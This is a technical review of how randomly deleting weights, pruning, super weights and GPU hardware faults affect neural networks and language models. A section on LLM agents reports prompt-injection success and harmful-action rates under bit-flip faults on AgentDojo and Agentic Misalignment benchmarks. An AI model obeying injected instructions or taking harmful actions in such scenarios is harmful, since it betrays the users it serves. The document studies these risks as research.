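None of these comparisons includes random deletion, and published perplexities for language models with 50% to 90% of their weights deleted at random are hard to find. The nearest baseline is a short experiment in *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), the paper that introduced DARE, which deletes parts of the changes made by fine-tuning. In this experiment, the researchers instead deleted 10% of the fine-tuned models' weights at random and divided the remaining weights by 0.9.

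| Model | Test | Intact | 10% deleted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-13B | Following instructions | 67.20 | 8.56 |
| WizardMath-13B | School mathematics | 64.22 | 0.38 |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | Programming | 63.41 | 0.00 |

The formulas for one neuron make a large loss plausible. At p = 0.1 with rescaling, the scatter in a sum is a third of √(Σcᵢ²), where cᵢ is the contribution of input i. If positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, the sum is often no larger than √(Σcᵢ²), so the error is about a third of the signal. This happens in every layer. The tests also require long answers, in which one wrong token can make the rest wrong.

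The paper reports similar failures with magnitude pruning, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Removing the smallest 10% of normally distributed weights reduces the sum of their squares by only 0.05%, and LLaMA-2-7B still has a perplexity of 16 after the smallest half of its weights is removed. The failures may have occurred because the deletions included parameters that pruning normally spares. Sun and colleagues, for example, prune only the large weight matrices inside the layers, not the tables that convert between tokens and internal signals. The experiment shows that deleting 10% of weights at random can ruin a large language model, but not that 10% is a general limit.

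Other random tests are milder or narrower. Roll and colleagues deleted weights from only one type of matrix at a time. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found that randomly silencing up to 15% of the neurons in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, made almost no difference in most cases, whereas silencing a few dozen chosen neurons did serious harm. Neither experiment gives a perplexity curve to compare with the pruning tables.

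### Inferring one result from the other

A random deletion test measures the effect of a typical mask, while a pruned network shows only that one carefully chosen mask does little harm. Even a layer of 100 weights has about 10²⁹ masks that delete exactly half of them, so one harmless mask is little evidence about the rest.

Pruning can also delete weights very unevenly across matrices. At 50% sparsity, ETAPS kept 71.5% of the weights in one early matrix of LLaMA-2-7B and 0.7% in another, while random deletion would leave about half in each. SparseGPT and ETAPS also change the surviving weights, whereas random deletion leaves them as they were. For all these reasons, a network that survives 50% pruning may fail when far fewer than 50% of its weights are deleted at random.

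Inferring that a network can be pruned from its robustness to random deletion is safer than inferring the reverse. If a network averages 90% accuracy over random masks that delete exactly half of its weights, at least one of those masks must give 90% or more, since they can't all be below the average. So there is a way to prune half the weights and keep at least 90% accuracy, but a particular pruning method may not find it. Magnitude pruning would miss it if the network relied on small weights with large inputs.

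*Language Models are Super Mario* reports that randomly deleting some of the changes made by fine-tuning and rescaling the rest usually worked better than pruning the smallest changes, especially at high deletion rates. A simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 90 changes of 0.01 and 10 changes of 0.05, which add up to 1.4. Removing the 90 smallest leaves 0.5, an error of 0.9. Deleting 90% at random and multiplying the rest by ten gives the right total on average, with a standard deviation of 0.55.

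Rescaling can't fix the pruned version, because multiplying the ten large changes by ten gives 5.0. The same problem occurred in a model with 7 billion parameters. With the smallest 70% of its fine-tuning changes removed, the model scored 46.70 on school mathematics. Rescaling the remaining changes reduced the score to 0.37.

### Whether pruning uses up redundancy

Pruning removes weights that a network can work without, but some of them might have protected it against faults. Suppose a neuron has 200 contributions of 0.05, which add up to 10. If pruning and retraining leave 20 contributions of 0.5, the sum is unchanged, but its standard deviation under random deletion at p = 0.1 rises from 0.21 to 0.67 because it depends on fewer weights. Removing weights that contributed almost nothing doesn't have this effect, because they weren't protecting the network. Light pruning may therefore leave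 fault tolerance largely intact, while heavy pruning should reduce it.

When SparseGPT prunes LLaMA-2-7B, removing the same number of weights does more damage at higher sparsity. Going from 50% to 60% sparsity raises perplexity from 7.00 to 10.20, while going from 80% to 90% raises it from 119 to 1,369. This is only indirect evidence about faults, because the later steps also remove weights that are more important.

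There is little direct evidence on whether pruning affects tolerance to random deletion. Dangarikar and Merkel found no clear effect in small digit classifiers. In *Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, Ribes, Malek and colleagues removed more than 87% of the weights from image classifiers and found that random single-bit faults could reduce the pruned networks' accuracy by up to 13.56%.

That loss can't be attributed to pruning alone, because the researchers had also restricted each layer to at most 128 distinct weight values and stored those values in a low-precision format. Many weights therefore share one stored value, and a single bit flip in it changes them all. In a layer with a million surviving weights and 128 values, about 7,800 weights would share each value on average. A cleaner test of pruning's effect would delete random weights from a pruned and an unpruned network with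 equal accuracy and no other compression.

If the hardware stores only the weights left after pruning, a pruned network has fewer weights that can fail. At 80% sparsity, it should have about a fifth as many faults. But each remaining weight is still as likely to fail as before, so the share of remaining weights lost stays the same. Pruning therefore helps most when faults are so rare that many chips have none.

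### Super weights

Some weights have no substitute, and the best-known examples are called super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set out to replicate the original finding in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They deleted the super weights that earlier researchers had located in five models, then measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions.

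| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-1B's perplexity rose 3,663-fold, and its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose even more, but its accuracy fell by only 13 points, probably because a multiple-choice test just compares four fixed answers. A model can assign all four very low probabilities and still rank the right one first. Anyone who tested the damaged OLMo-7B on ARC-Easy alone would conclude that it had become somewhat worse and would miss that it could no longer predict ordinary text.

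Super weights matter because of unusually large signals called activation outliers. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, traced how these arise in Llama-3-8B:

1. In the second of the model's 32 layers, two matrices expand the signal. For the marker at the start of the text, they produce a few enormous values.
2. A third matrix, the down projection, compresses the signal again and passes the large values on.
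3. Residual connections carry them through the later layers.
4. In those layers, attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens) concentrates heavily on the token with the large values.

Most super weights are in down-projection matrices, so deleting one can remove a large value there and disturb every later layer. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes such outliers to the softmax function, which makes each token's attention shares add up to one. The paper argues that the outliers act as scaling factors that help the model limit unnecessary attention.

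Oh and colleagues also compared the effects of deleting different rows from the two matrices in step 1. Deleting the five rows that produced the largest values, which hold 0.0005% of the model's weights, raised the perplexity of Llama-3-8B from 5.75 to 104.57. Deleting all the other rows, which hold thousands of times as many weights, raised it only to 10.15. In the larger Llama-3.1-405B, deleting the five rows raised perplexity from 1.41 to 1,785.56, while deleting the others raised it to 2.47.

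The large signals seem to depend on the model's structure rather than on the text. When Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest signals for every passage.

### Why size alone doesn't identify them

Subramanian and colleagues also deleted the two largest weights in each of five other models: Gemma-2-9B-it, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and three Llama models (3.2-1B, 3.2-3B and 3.1-8B-Instruct). Perplexity changed by less than 0.2%, and accuracy barely changed. Qwen2.5's largest weights were bigger than OLMo-1B's, so a large size alone does not make a weight critical.

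The paper also suggests that some models may have no super weights. The experiment doesn't show this, because it tested the two ways of choosing weights on different models. A better test would delete the largest weights in Llama-3-8B, where the critical ones are known, or look for activation outliers in the five models that seemed unaffected. The paper is also inconsistent about the OLMo models, since its methods section says the deleted weights came from a ranking by size, but its results section says they came from the published list.

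Outliers are not always critical. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the single largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only slightly, while doing the same to LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion, unlike most language models, left it producing repetitive loops. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025), replacing the outlier channels in LLaMA-3.2-3B's attention matrices with average values raised perplexity from 7.83 to 10.97, but replacing the same number of random channels raised it to 14.04. Replacing outliers among the normalisation parameters instead raised it to 61.95.

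Normalisation parameters were already a known weak point. *BERT Busters* (2021) tested BERT, an older language model from Google, by setting these parameters to zero at a few outlier positions. This changed less than 0.001% of the model's weights but badly damaged its predictions. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, combined size and sensitivity by giving each weight w the score −wg, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to w. In Llama-3.2-3B, deleting about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, or one in two million, brought performance close to zero on most of the tasks they tried. Deleting weights chosen by size alone or slope alone did less harm.

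Their theory explains only part of this result. To a first approximation, deleting a weight changes the loss by −wg, so deleting weights with large negative scores should improve the model, but the model collapsed. The approximation holds only for small changes around the intact weights, and setting 1,500 of them to zero is evidently too large a change.

### Neurons that fail only together

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, silencing between 3 and 45 neurons raised perplexity at least tenfold in each of 21 language models. The researchers added noise to the model's input, ranked neurons by how much their outputs changed, and silenced them in that order. Silencing three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from 10.23 to 22,400. The rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude that the abstract attributes to a 72-billion-parameter model came from the much smaller Gemma-7B. Silencing up to 1,000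 random neurons in three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters raised perplexity only gradually.

In two of the smaller models, when some critical neurons were silenced, the others could compensate. The table shows each model's perplexity after silencing different numbers of its four critical neurons.

| Model | None | Any one | Any three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.9 | 18.1 to 18.5 | 22.7 to 24.9 | 1,585,571 |
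| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 | 15.4 to 30.2 | 386,563 |

This may help explain why deleting two large weights had no effect on the closely related models that Subramanian and colleagues tested. If several weights perform an essential function together, removing too few of them will show no effect.

Chance faults and attacks pose different risks. If four neurons each fail independently with probability 0.01, all four fail together in only one of 100 million trials on average, but an attacker who knows where they are can disable them all at once. A single indispensable weight, like the one in Mistral-7B, makes a network vulnerable to both chance faults and attacks.

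### How often random masks miss a critical weight

Suppose a network has one critical weight. A random mask deletes it with probability p, so n independent masks all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, a tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

masks, rounded up.

| Deletion rate | Chance that one mask hits it | Chance that ten masks miss it | Masks for a 95% chance of a hit |
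|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 299 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 0.35 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 0.001 | 5 |

Raising the deletion rate makes a random mask more likely to remove a critical weight, but makes the effect of losing that weight harder to recognise. If a network has already collapsed because half of its weights are missing, losing one more makes no visible difference. Critical weights are easiest to detect at low rates, where most masks do little harm, but finding them at those rates takes the most masks.

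The chance of detecting critical weights also depends on how many there are and how many must be deleted before the model fails. If deleting any one of six weights would ruin the model, 50 random masks at p = 0.01 have a 95% chance of deleting at least one of them. If the model fails only when all six are deleted, the chance per mask is one in a trillion, and no practical number of random masks will reveal the problem.

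Mean accuracy and median perplexity can hide a rare collapse even when a random mask causes one. Suppose that deleting 1% of Mistral-7B's weights does no harm unless the mask includes the super weight. If one mask in 100 includes it, mean accuracy on ARC-Easy falls from 80.3% to 79.8%, which looks like slight, general damage. A single collapse makes mean perplexity infinite, which overstates the typical damage, while the median stays at 8.08.

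Testers should therefore report the mean score, the worst mask's score and several quantiles, such as the median and the 5th and 1st percentiles. The share of masks that fail outright is also useful if the tester defines failure in advance.

The worst result can be interpreted only if the number of masks tested is known, since testing more masks gives more chances of a bad one. With 59 random masks, there is a 95% chance that at least one belongs to the worst 5% of all possible masks. For the same chance of including one from the worst 1%, 299 masks are needed. If 100 masks produce no collapse, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 3%.

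Saving the random seed of the worst mask lets others reproduce it. They can then restore the deleted weights in groups, halving the list each time, to find which ones caused the collapse. If a single weight is responsible, finding it in a list of a million takes about 20 rounds.

A tester can also look for critical weights directly. Recording the largest signals in a language model takes one ordinary run per passage of text, which is much cheaper than hundreds of masked evaluations. The tester can then run one set of masks that always delete a suspect weight and another set that always keep it. If A is the average accuracy with the weight deleted and B the average with it kept, the expected accuracy under random deletion is

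pA + (1 − p)B.

With 50 masks in each set, this method shows the rare collapse more clearly than 100 ordinary masks at p = 0.01, of which only one, on average, would delete the weight. It works only for weights the tester already suspects are critical, so ordinary random masks are still needed to find the others.

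## What deletion tests show about deployed systems

Deployed networks rarely lose weights at random. In a data centre, error-correcting memory repairs most flipped bits and stops the program when it can't. Most undetected errors come from faulty arithmetic instead. Deletion tests still measure how much redundancy a network has, but recent experiments on language-model agents suggest that accuracy scores don't measure several effects that matter in use.

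### What error-correcting memory lets through

An error-correcting code (ECC) stores check bits alongside the data. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, and each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A single flipped bit causes mismatches in a combination of groups unique to that bit, so the memory controller can identify it and flip it back. Two flips cause mismatches in a combination that corresponds to no single bit, so the controller detects an error but can't locate it. Three flips can cause the same mismatches as one flip of a different bit, in which case the controller flips that correct bit and leaves four wrong bits.

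Data-centre GPUs, the chips that train and run most large models, use codes of this kind. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) covers the 27,756 GPUs of Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and reports 295 double-bit errors from January 2020 to May 2022. That is about one every 71 hours across the whole machine. Each error ended the job running on that GPU. The GPU's software can then retire the damaged page of memory so that later jobs don't use it.

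If such an error occurred in a language model's weights, the service would stop and restart with a clean copy. An accuracy curve can't show this outcome, because the model is either intact or offline.

The errors were also unevenly spread. Only 112 of Summit's GPUs had any double-bit errors, and one GPU had about 31 of the 295. Among the 33 GPUs with more than one, the mean gap between errors was almost 20 days but the median was 20 hours, because the errors came in streaks.

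Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, found similar bursts on three newer supercomputers with 10,693 GPUs. On one of them, Delta, 65% of the single-bit errors over about 13 months occurred on a single day. Fewer than 0.53% of the GPUs on each machine had a double-bit error, but Polaris's rate of such errors was over 2,500 times Delta's. For the still newer H100, *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports ten double-bit errors and five failed attempts to replace a bad row of memory with a spare, too few to establish a pattern.

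Random deletion gives every weight the same risk, but in these fleets, most GPUs have no uncorrectable errors and a few have many. So hardly any GPU has an error rate close to the average.

Some errors escape ECC altogether. Altenbernd and colleagues list errors during computation, errors on unprotected communication paths, and memory errors of three or more bits. If flips were independent and each bit had a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, about one 72-bit word in 14,000 would have a single flip and one in 17 trillion would have three. Real flips cluster, which makes triple errors much more likely. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* reports that multi-bit errors fell close together when a neutron beam struck GPU memory. The paper proposes codes designed around those patterns, which cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with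 the standard code.

### Silent errors in arithmetic

Silent data corruption is a hardware error that changes a result without any warning. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for it in language-model training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Their detector uses two checks. The first relies on an identity for matrix products. If C = AB and **1** is a column of ones, then

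C**1** = A(B**1**),

so the row sums of the result can be checked without repeating the whole multiplication. The second check compares intermediate results that training calculates twice anyway to save memory. On a healthy chip, the two copies agree bit for bit.

Over 35 million GPU-hours, the detector found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, close to Summit's rate of about one double-bit error per 2 million, though the chips and workloads differ. At that rate, a training job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Altenbernd and colleagues cite similar experience elsewhere, with one disruption every week or two for Google's Gemini models and six in 54 days for Meta.

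On one faulty GPU, a matrix multiplication that should have returned −8.58 × 10²⁰ sometimes returned a value near zero, sometimes a large value with the wrong sign and sometimes infinity. On another, the errors appeared at regularly spaced positions in the output, mostly in runs of four. Lei and colleagues traced them to the matrix hardware in a single execution unit. They also re-examined eight faulty machines and found arithmetic faults in seven and a memory fault in the other, where a bit flipped without triggering ECC.

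In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 23 defective GPUs from the same company. ECC error counts did not correlate with the silent errors. About 40% of the defects appeared only after roughly a year of use. Whether a chip gave a wrong answer depended on the operation, the number format and the input values. The average error was below 0.001 on one GPU and on the order of 10,000 on another.

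These errors can also affect a model before deployment. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on machines that Amazon's cloud platform had withdrawn from production because of silent errors. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, some of the models ended up with different weights, and fine-tuning produced sudden jumps in the loss. A deletion test can't detect this damage because it uses the trained weights as the intact baseline.

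### How much of this resembles scattered zeros

The near-zero matrix result is the closest match to deletion, because for that calculation it has the same effect as deleting every weight that feeds the affected output. The weights are still correct in memory, though, and the next calculation may be correct. The other wrong results look more like sign reversal or a flipped exponent bit, and the tiny errors that Zheng and colleagues measured look more like Gaussian noise. None of these faults amounts to a random selection of weights, since a defective unit damages whichever outputs it calculates.

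Software does sometimes set weights to zero. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes an earlier scheme for image models that works like Qin and colleagues' weight nulling and uses the lowest bit of each parameter as the check bit. The scheme kept accuracy above 85% at bit error rates up to 0.00002. With 32-bit parameters, that rate would zero about 0.06% of them, while most published deletion tests start at deletion rates more than a hundred times higher.

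### One damaged weight in an agent

A language-model agent works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as calling a software tool, receives the result and chooses the next action. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (October 2026), Rubey, Coalson and colleagues tested what happens to agents when a weight is wrong throughout a task. In each faulty run, they picked one weight at random, flipped two of its bits and left it that way until the run ended. The tools and the rest of the system worked normally.

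The study covers 6,814 runs of 218 tasks, over 4,300 of them with faults. The tasks come from three benchmarks:

- HomeBench, in which a model turns requests into commands for smart-home devices
- AgentDojo, in which an agent uses tools while some of the text it reads contains hostile instructions
- Agentic Misalignment, in which a model makes decisions in scenarios that give it a reason to do harm.

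Rubey and colleagues chose two-bit faults because single-error-correcting memory can't repair them. On Summit, however, the memory detected double-bit errors and the job ended. The experiment therefore better represents memory without error detection, or the rare fault that escapes detection, than a data-centre GPU with working error correction.

On HomeBench, the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, fell from 75.6% to 71.4% accuracy. Its average output rose by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens per run. Average output also rose by 31.7% on Agentic Misalignment and by 5.6% on AgentDojo. Across the three benchmarks, 96% of the extra tokens came from runs with "token storms", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its limit. Median output rose much less than the mean, by 3.8% to 16.6%, because a small share of runs produced most of the extra tokens.

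AgentDojo allows several turns, so an agent can correct its mistakes. The table shows how often the two main errors occurred in faulty runs and how often the agent still completed the task.

| Model | Token storms | Task still completed | Malformed tool calls | Task still completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

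Agents repaired malformed calls in two ways. Some found that the change they wanted hadn't happened and tried again, while others compared the call with the tool's specification and corrected it. No agent recovered from a token storm, because the output contained no valid action and the benchmark ended the run.

The 61.4% figure needs caution because the paper describes it both as a share of runs and as a share of tool calls. Faults alone are also unlikely to explain such a high rate, since only one in eight two-bit faults would touch the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. Qwen3.8-27B may produce many malformed calls even with its weights intact.

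Some faults left the agent fluent and its actions valid in form but wrong in content. For example, it misread a number, changed a transaction without justification and sent a report to the wrong recipient. Rubey and colleagues don't estimate how common these errors are.

They also measured two kinds of safety-relevant behaviour. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as a message or web page. The prompt-injection figures cover only pairs of intact and faulty runs in which the agent completed its task correctly, so that broken agents wouldn't count as safe. Each entry gives the rate without faults, then with them.

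| Model | Successful prompt injections | Harmful actions | Harmful behaviour, as judged by a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% → 32.5% | 33.3% → 42.2% | 38.9% → 46.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% → 3.0% | 5.6% → 3.4% | 11.1% → 6.7% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% → 49.7% | 5.6% → 4.5% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

Average susceptibility to prompt injection barely changed. But when the researchers tested Qwen3.6-27B on all the AgentDojo samples with one fault that had already caused a successful attack, attack success rose from 31.0% to 43.0%. In the tasks based on the messaging program Slack, it rose from 57.0% to 92.0%. The share of tasks completed went from 56.0% to 58.0%, so a test of ordinary performance would not have revealed the problem. The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

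The rate of harmful actions rose by 8.9 points in Qwen3.6-27B and fell slightly in the other two models. The percentages are consistent with about 54 intact and 90 faulty runs per model. With that many runs, the standard error of Qwen3.6-27B's rise would be about 8 points, so chance could explain it. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

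All of these faults were bit flips, and nobody has tested whether deleting weights produces the same mix of failures. Deleting one random weight out of 27 billion would almost never have a visible effect, so a comparable study would need to delete enough weights to lower HomeBench accuracy to the same 71.4%. It would also keep each mask for the whole task and measure tokens, repairs, prompt injection and harmful actions.

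### What an accuracy curve leaves unmeasured

A fault can make a model much more expensive to run while hardly changing its accuracy. Suppose an intact model writes an average of 1,656 tokens per task, and a fault makes it repeat itself on 2% of tasks until it reaches a limit of 40,000 tokens. Accuracy falls by at most 2 percentage points, but average output rises by 46%. The increase depends on the limit, which the operator sets. Testers should therefore record the mean and median output length and the share of outputs that reach the limit.

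Accuracy also counts all wrong answers equally. Software can reject a malformed command, and a person will notice a page of repeated words, but a valid payment of the wrong amount may go through. If deletion causes a model to produce fewer unusable outputs and more plausible wrong ones, the damage gets worse even if accuracy stays the same. Testers can account for this by counting the two kinds of error separately.

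Safety-relevant behaviour needs its own tests, and it matters how long each mask stays in place during them. Rubey and colleagues drew a new fault for every run in their main experiment. To measure how harmful a single fault could be, they instead kept it in place across a whole benchmark. The equivalent in a deletion study would be to run the full set of safety tests on each mask.

A wrong weight affects every step of a long task. If a damaged model failed 1% of steps independently and couldn't recover, it would complete only 61% of 50-step tasks. Real agents repair some errors, which raises that figure. But their errors aren't independent, because the same damaged weight affects both the work and the checking. Single-answer accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often a damaged agent finishes a long task. Reloading the weights repairs the model but doesn't undo its earlier actions, such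 as deleting a file or sending a message.

### Whether tolerance carries over between faults

Deletion tests would be more useful if networks that tolerate deletion also tolerated other faults. No study directly settles whether they do, but two from 2026 trained networks on one kind of damage and tested them on another.

Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, compared two ways of preparing an image classifier for errors in its weights. One adds random Gaussian noise to the weights during training. The other, sharpness-aware minimisation, moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and trains the network to do well there. They tested both methods on noise from a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often than Gaussian noise does, and on simulations of two kinds of analogue memory. The table gives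 the best accuracy for each method, in per cent, with a constant amount of disturbance during training.

| Training | Mild Laplace noise | Strong Laplace noise | Flash memory (small errors) | Resistive memory (large errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.49 | 54.08 | 79.31 | 65.61 |
| Sharpness-aware | 79.75 | 62.25 | 80.28 | 68.42 |
| Gaussian noise | 78.30 | 68.00 | 78.95 | 73.96 |
| Laplace noise | 78.67 | 68.27 | not tested | not tested |

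Networks trained with Gaussian noise also tolerated Laplace noise well, and training on the exact noise used in the test added less than half a point. Gaussian training also helped on simulated resistive memory, whose errors depend on the weight's value in a more complicated way, but not on flash memory. The paper reports that both methods improved on ordinary training on the simulated hardware, but its figures for flash show noise training slightly behind ordinary training.

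Jacobson and colleagues argue that the shape of the noise matters little because each neuron adds up many errors, and such sums are close to normally distributed. This argument applies to deletion at moderate rates in wide layers, once the tester has corrected for shrinkage. It fails when one error dominates the sum, which can happen when an exponent bit flips or a weight saturates. Jacobson and colleagues did not test deletion or either of these faults.

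The second study, *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, is closer to the question. Ma and Bloom (2026) trained small networks for use in places such as orbit, where particles flip bits in memory. During training, they set blocks of neighbouring weights to zero, covering 25% of each layer's columns, and separately reversed the signs of 15%. They then tested the networks on a different fault, bursts of adjacent bit flips in 8-bit weights. The networks also had a repair method that detects values out of line with the rest of their row and recalculates them from their neighbours.

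To measure the effect of the mismatch, Ma and Bloom trained another set of networks on the real bit bursts, at about the same severity. Averaged over six tasks, faults caused about 3% less excess error in these networks, and the uncertainty range included no difference. On individual tasks, training on the real faults ranged from 12% better to 6% worse. Zeros and sign reversals were therefore an adequate substitute for bit flips in training.

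This experiment supports only limited conclusions. Both sets of networks used the repair method, which may have hidden differences between them. Removing sign reversals from training barely changed the results, so the reversals probably contributed little. Flipping a bit in an 8-bit number can't produce an enormous value. The networks also had only 18,000 to 70,000 parameters. The experiment compared two ways of training a network and didn't test whether the damage from one fault predicts the damage from another.

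Ma and Bloom's method worked better than error-correcting codes (ECC) over the full range of damage, but worse when damage was light. When up to 1% of the weight bits had flipped, ECC reduced the median excess error to 0.49 of that in unprotected networks, while their method reduced it only to 0.76. Over the full range, their method reduced it to 0.72, but ECC reduced it only to 0.99 because it can't repair large bursts. Networks using their method tolerated more damage than those using ECC when a third of particle strikes flipped several bits at once, but less when only a tenth did.

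### A cheap first screen, or false assurance

Testers can use deletion to compare designs before anyone has chosen the hardware, which is the best argument for it. Many faults do more harm to a network that depends on a few weights, and deletion reveals that dependence with little effort. It is particularly suitable for comparing versions of one network, such as those before and after compression. Ma and Bloom's results also suggest that setting weights to zero reproduces much of the important effect of bounded bit errors.

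The argument against deletion testing is that people may take a good score as evidence of safety. Khan and Sabuj's memristor network, for example, still worked fairly well when some of its cells were stuck at zero, but failed when the same share were stuck at the maximum. Hardware engineers have had a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic stress tests missed over 60% of defective GPUs, and they now replay the actual training work that went wrong.

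Comparisons between models can also mislead. In Jacobson and colleagues' tests with Gaussian noise, sharpness-aware training scored 79.12% and noise training 77.65% at low noise strength, but at high strength they scored 53.61% and 61.36%. Since the ranking reversed as the noise got stronger, a ranking at 40% deletion may not hold at 0.1%.

Realistic damage rates are often very low. Ma and Bloom use a rate of about one upset per million bits per day in low Earth orbit. At that rate, about 0.3% of a network's 8-bit weights would suffer an upset each year, and reaching 40% would take about 175 years. A deletion curve that starts at 10% of weights is therefore not useful to a satellite operator who reloads the weights every month.

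Deletion is therefore better for finding weak networks than for approving strong ones. A network that collapses at a low deletion rate p deserves attention if it also collapses when the surviving weights are divided by 1 − p. Otherwise the cause may be shrinkage, which most hardware faults don't produce. A network that passes may still have a critical weight that the random masks missed, and it should also be tested with the faults of its intended hardware.

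The table suggests a main test for four kinds of deployment.

| Deployment | What tends to fail | Fault model for the main test | Where deletion fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive-memory chip | Cells stuck on or off, broken rows and columns, drift and programming errors | Stuck-on and stuck-off faults in each cell separately, whole lines lost, and Gaussian noise on all weights | Stuck-off cells where one cell carries the weight, or pairs that the chip has reset to zero |
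| Quantised edge device | Bit flips in 8-bit or smaller weights, especially at low voltage | Random bit flips in the device's own number format, at its measured error rate | A rough substitute if the weights use most of the format's range, and a close one if the device zeroes faulty weights |
| Satellite | Single flips and bursts of neighbouring flips that build up until the weights are reloaded | Accumulating bursts in the stored format, with any ECC and the reloading schedule included | Blocks of zeros in training, and low-rate tests for early comparisons |
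| Data-centre language model | Stopped jobs, silent arithmetic errors that recur on a few GPUs, and rare memory errors that escape ECC | Wrong values at recurring positions in matrix results, and multi-bit weight faults, tested on whole tasks with cost and safety scores | Comparing the redundancy of model versions |
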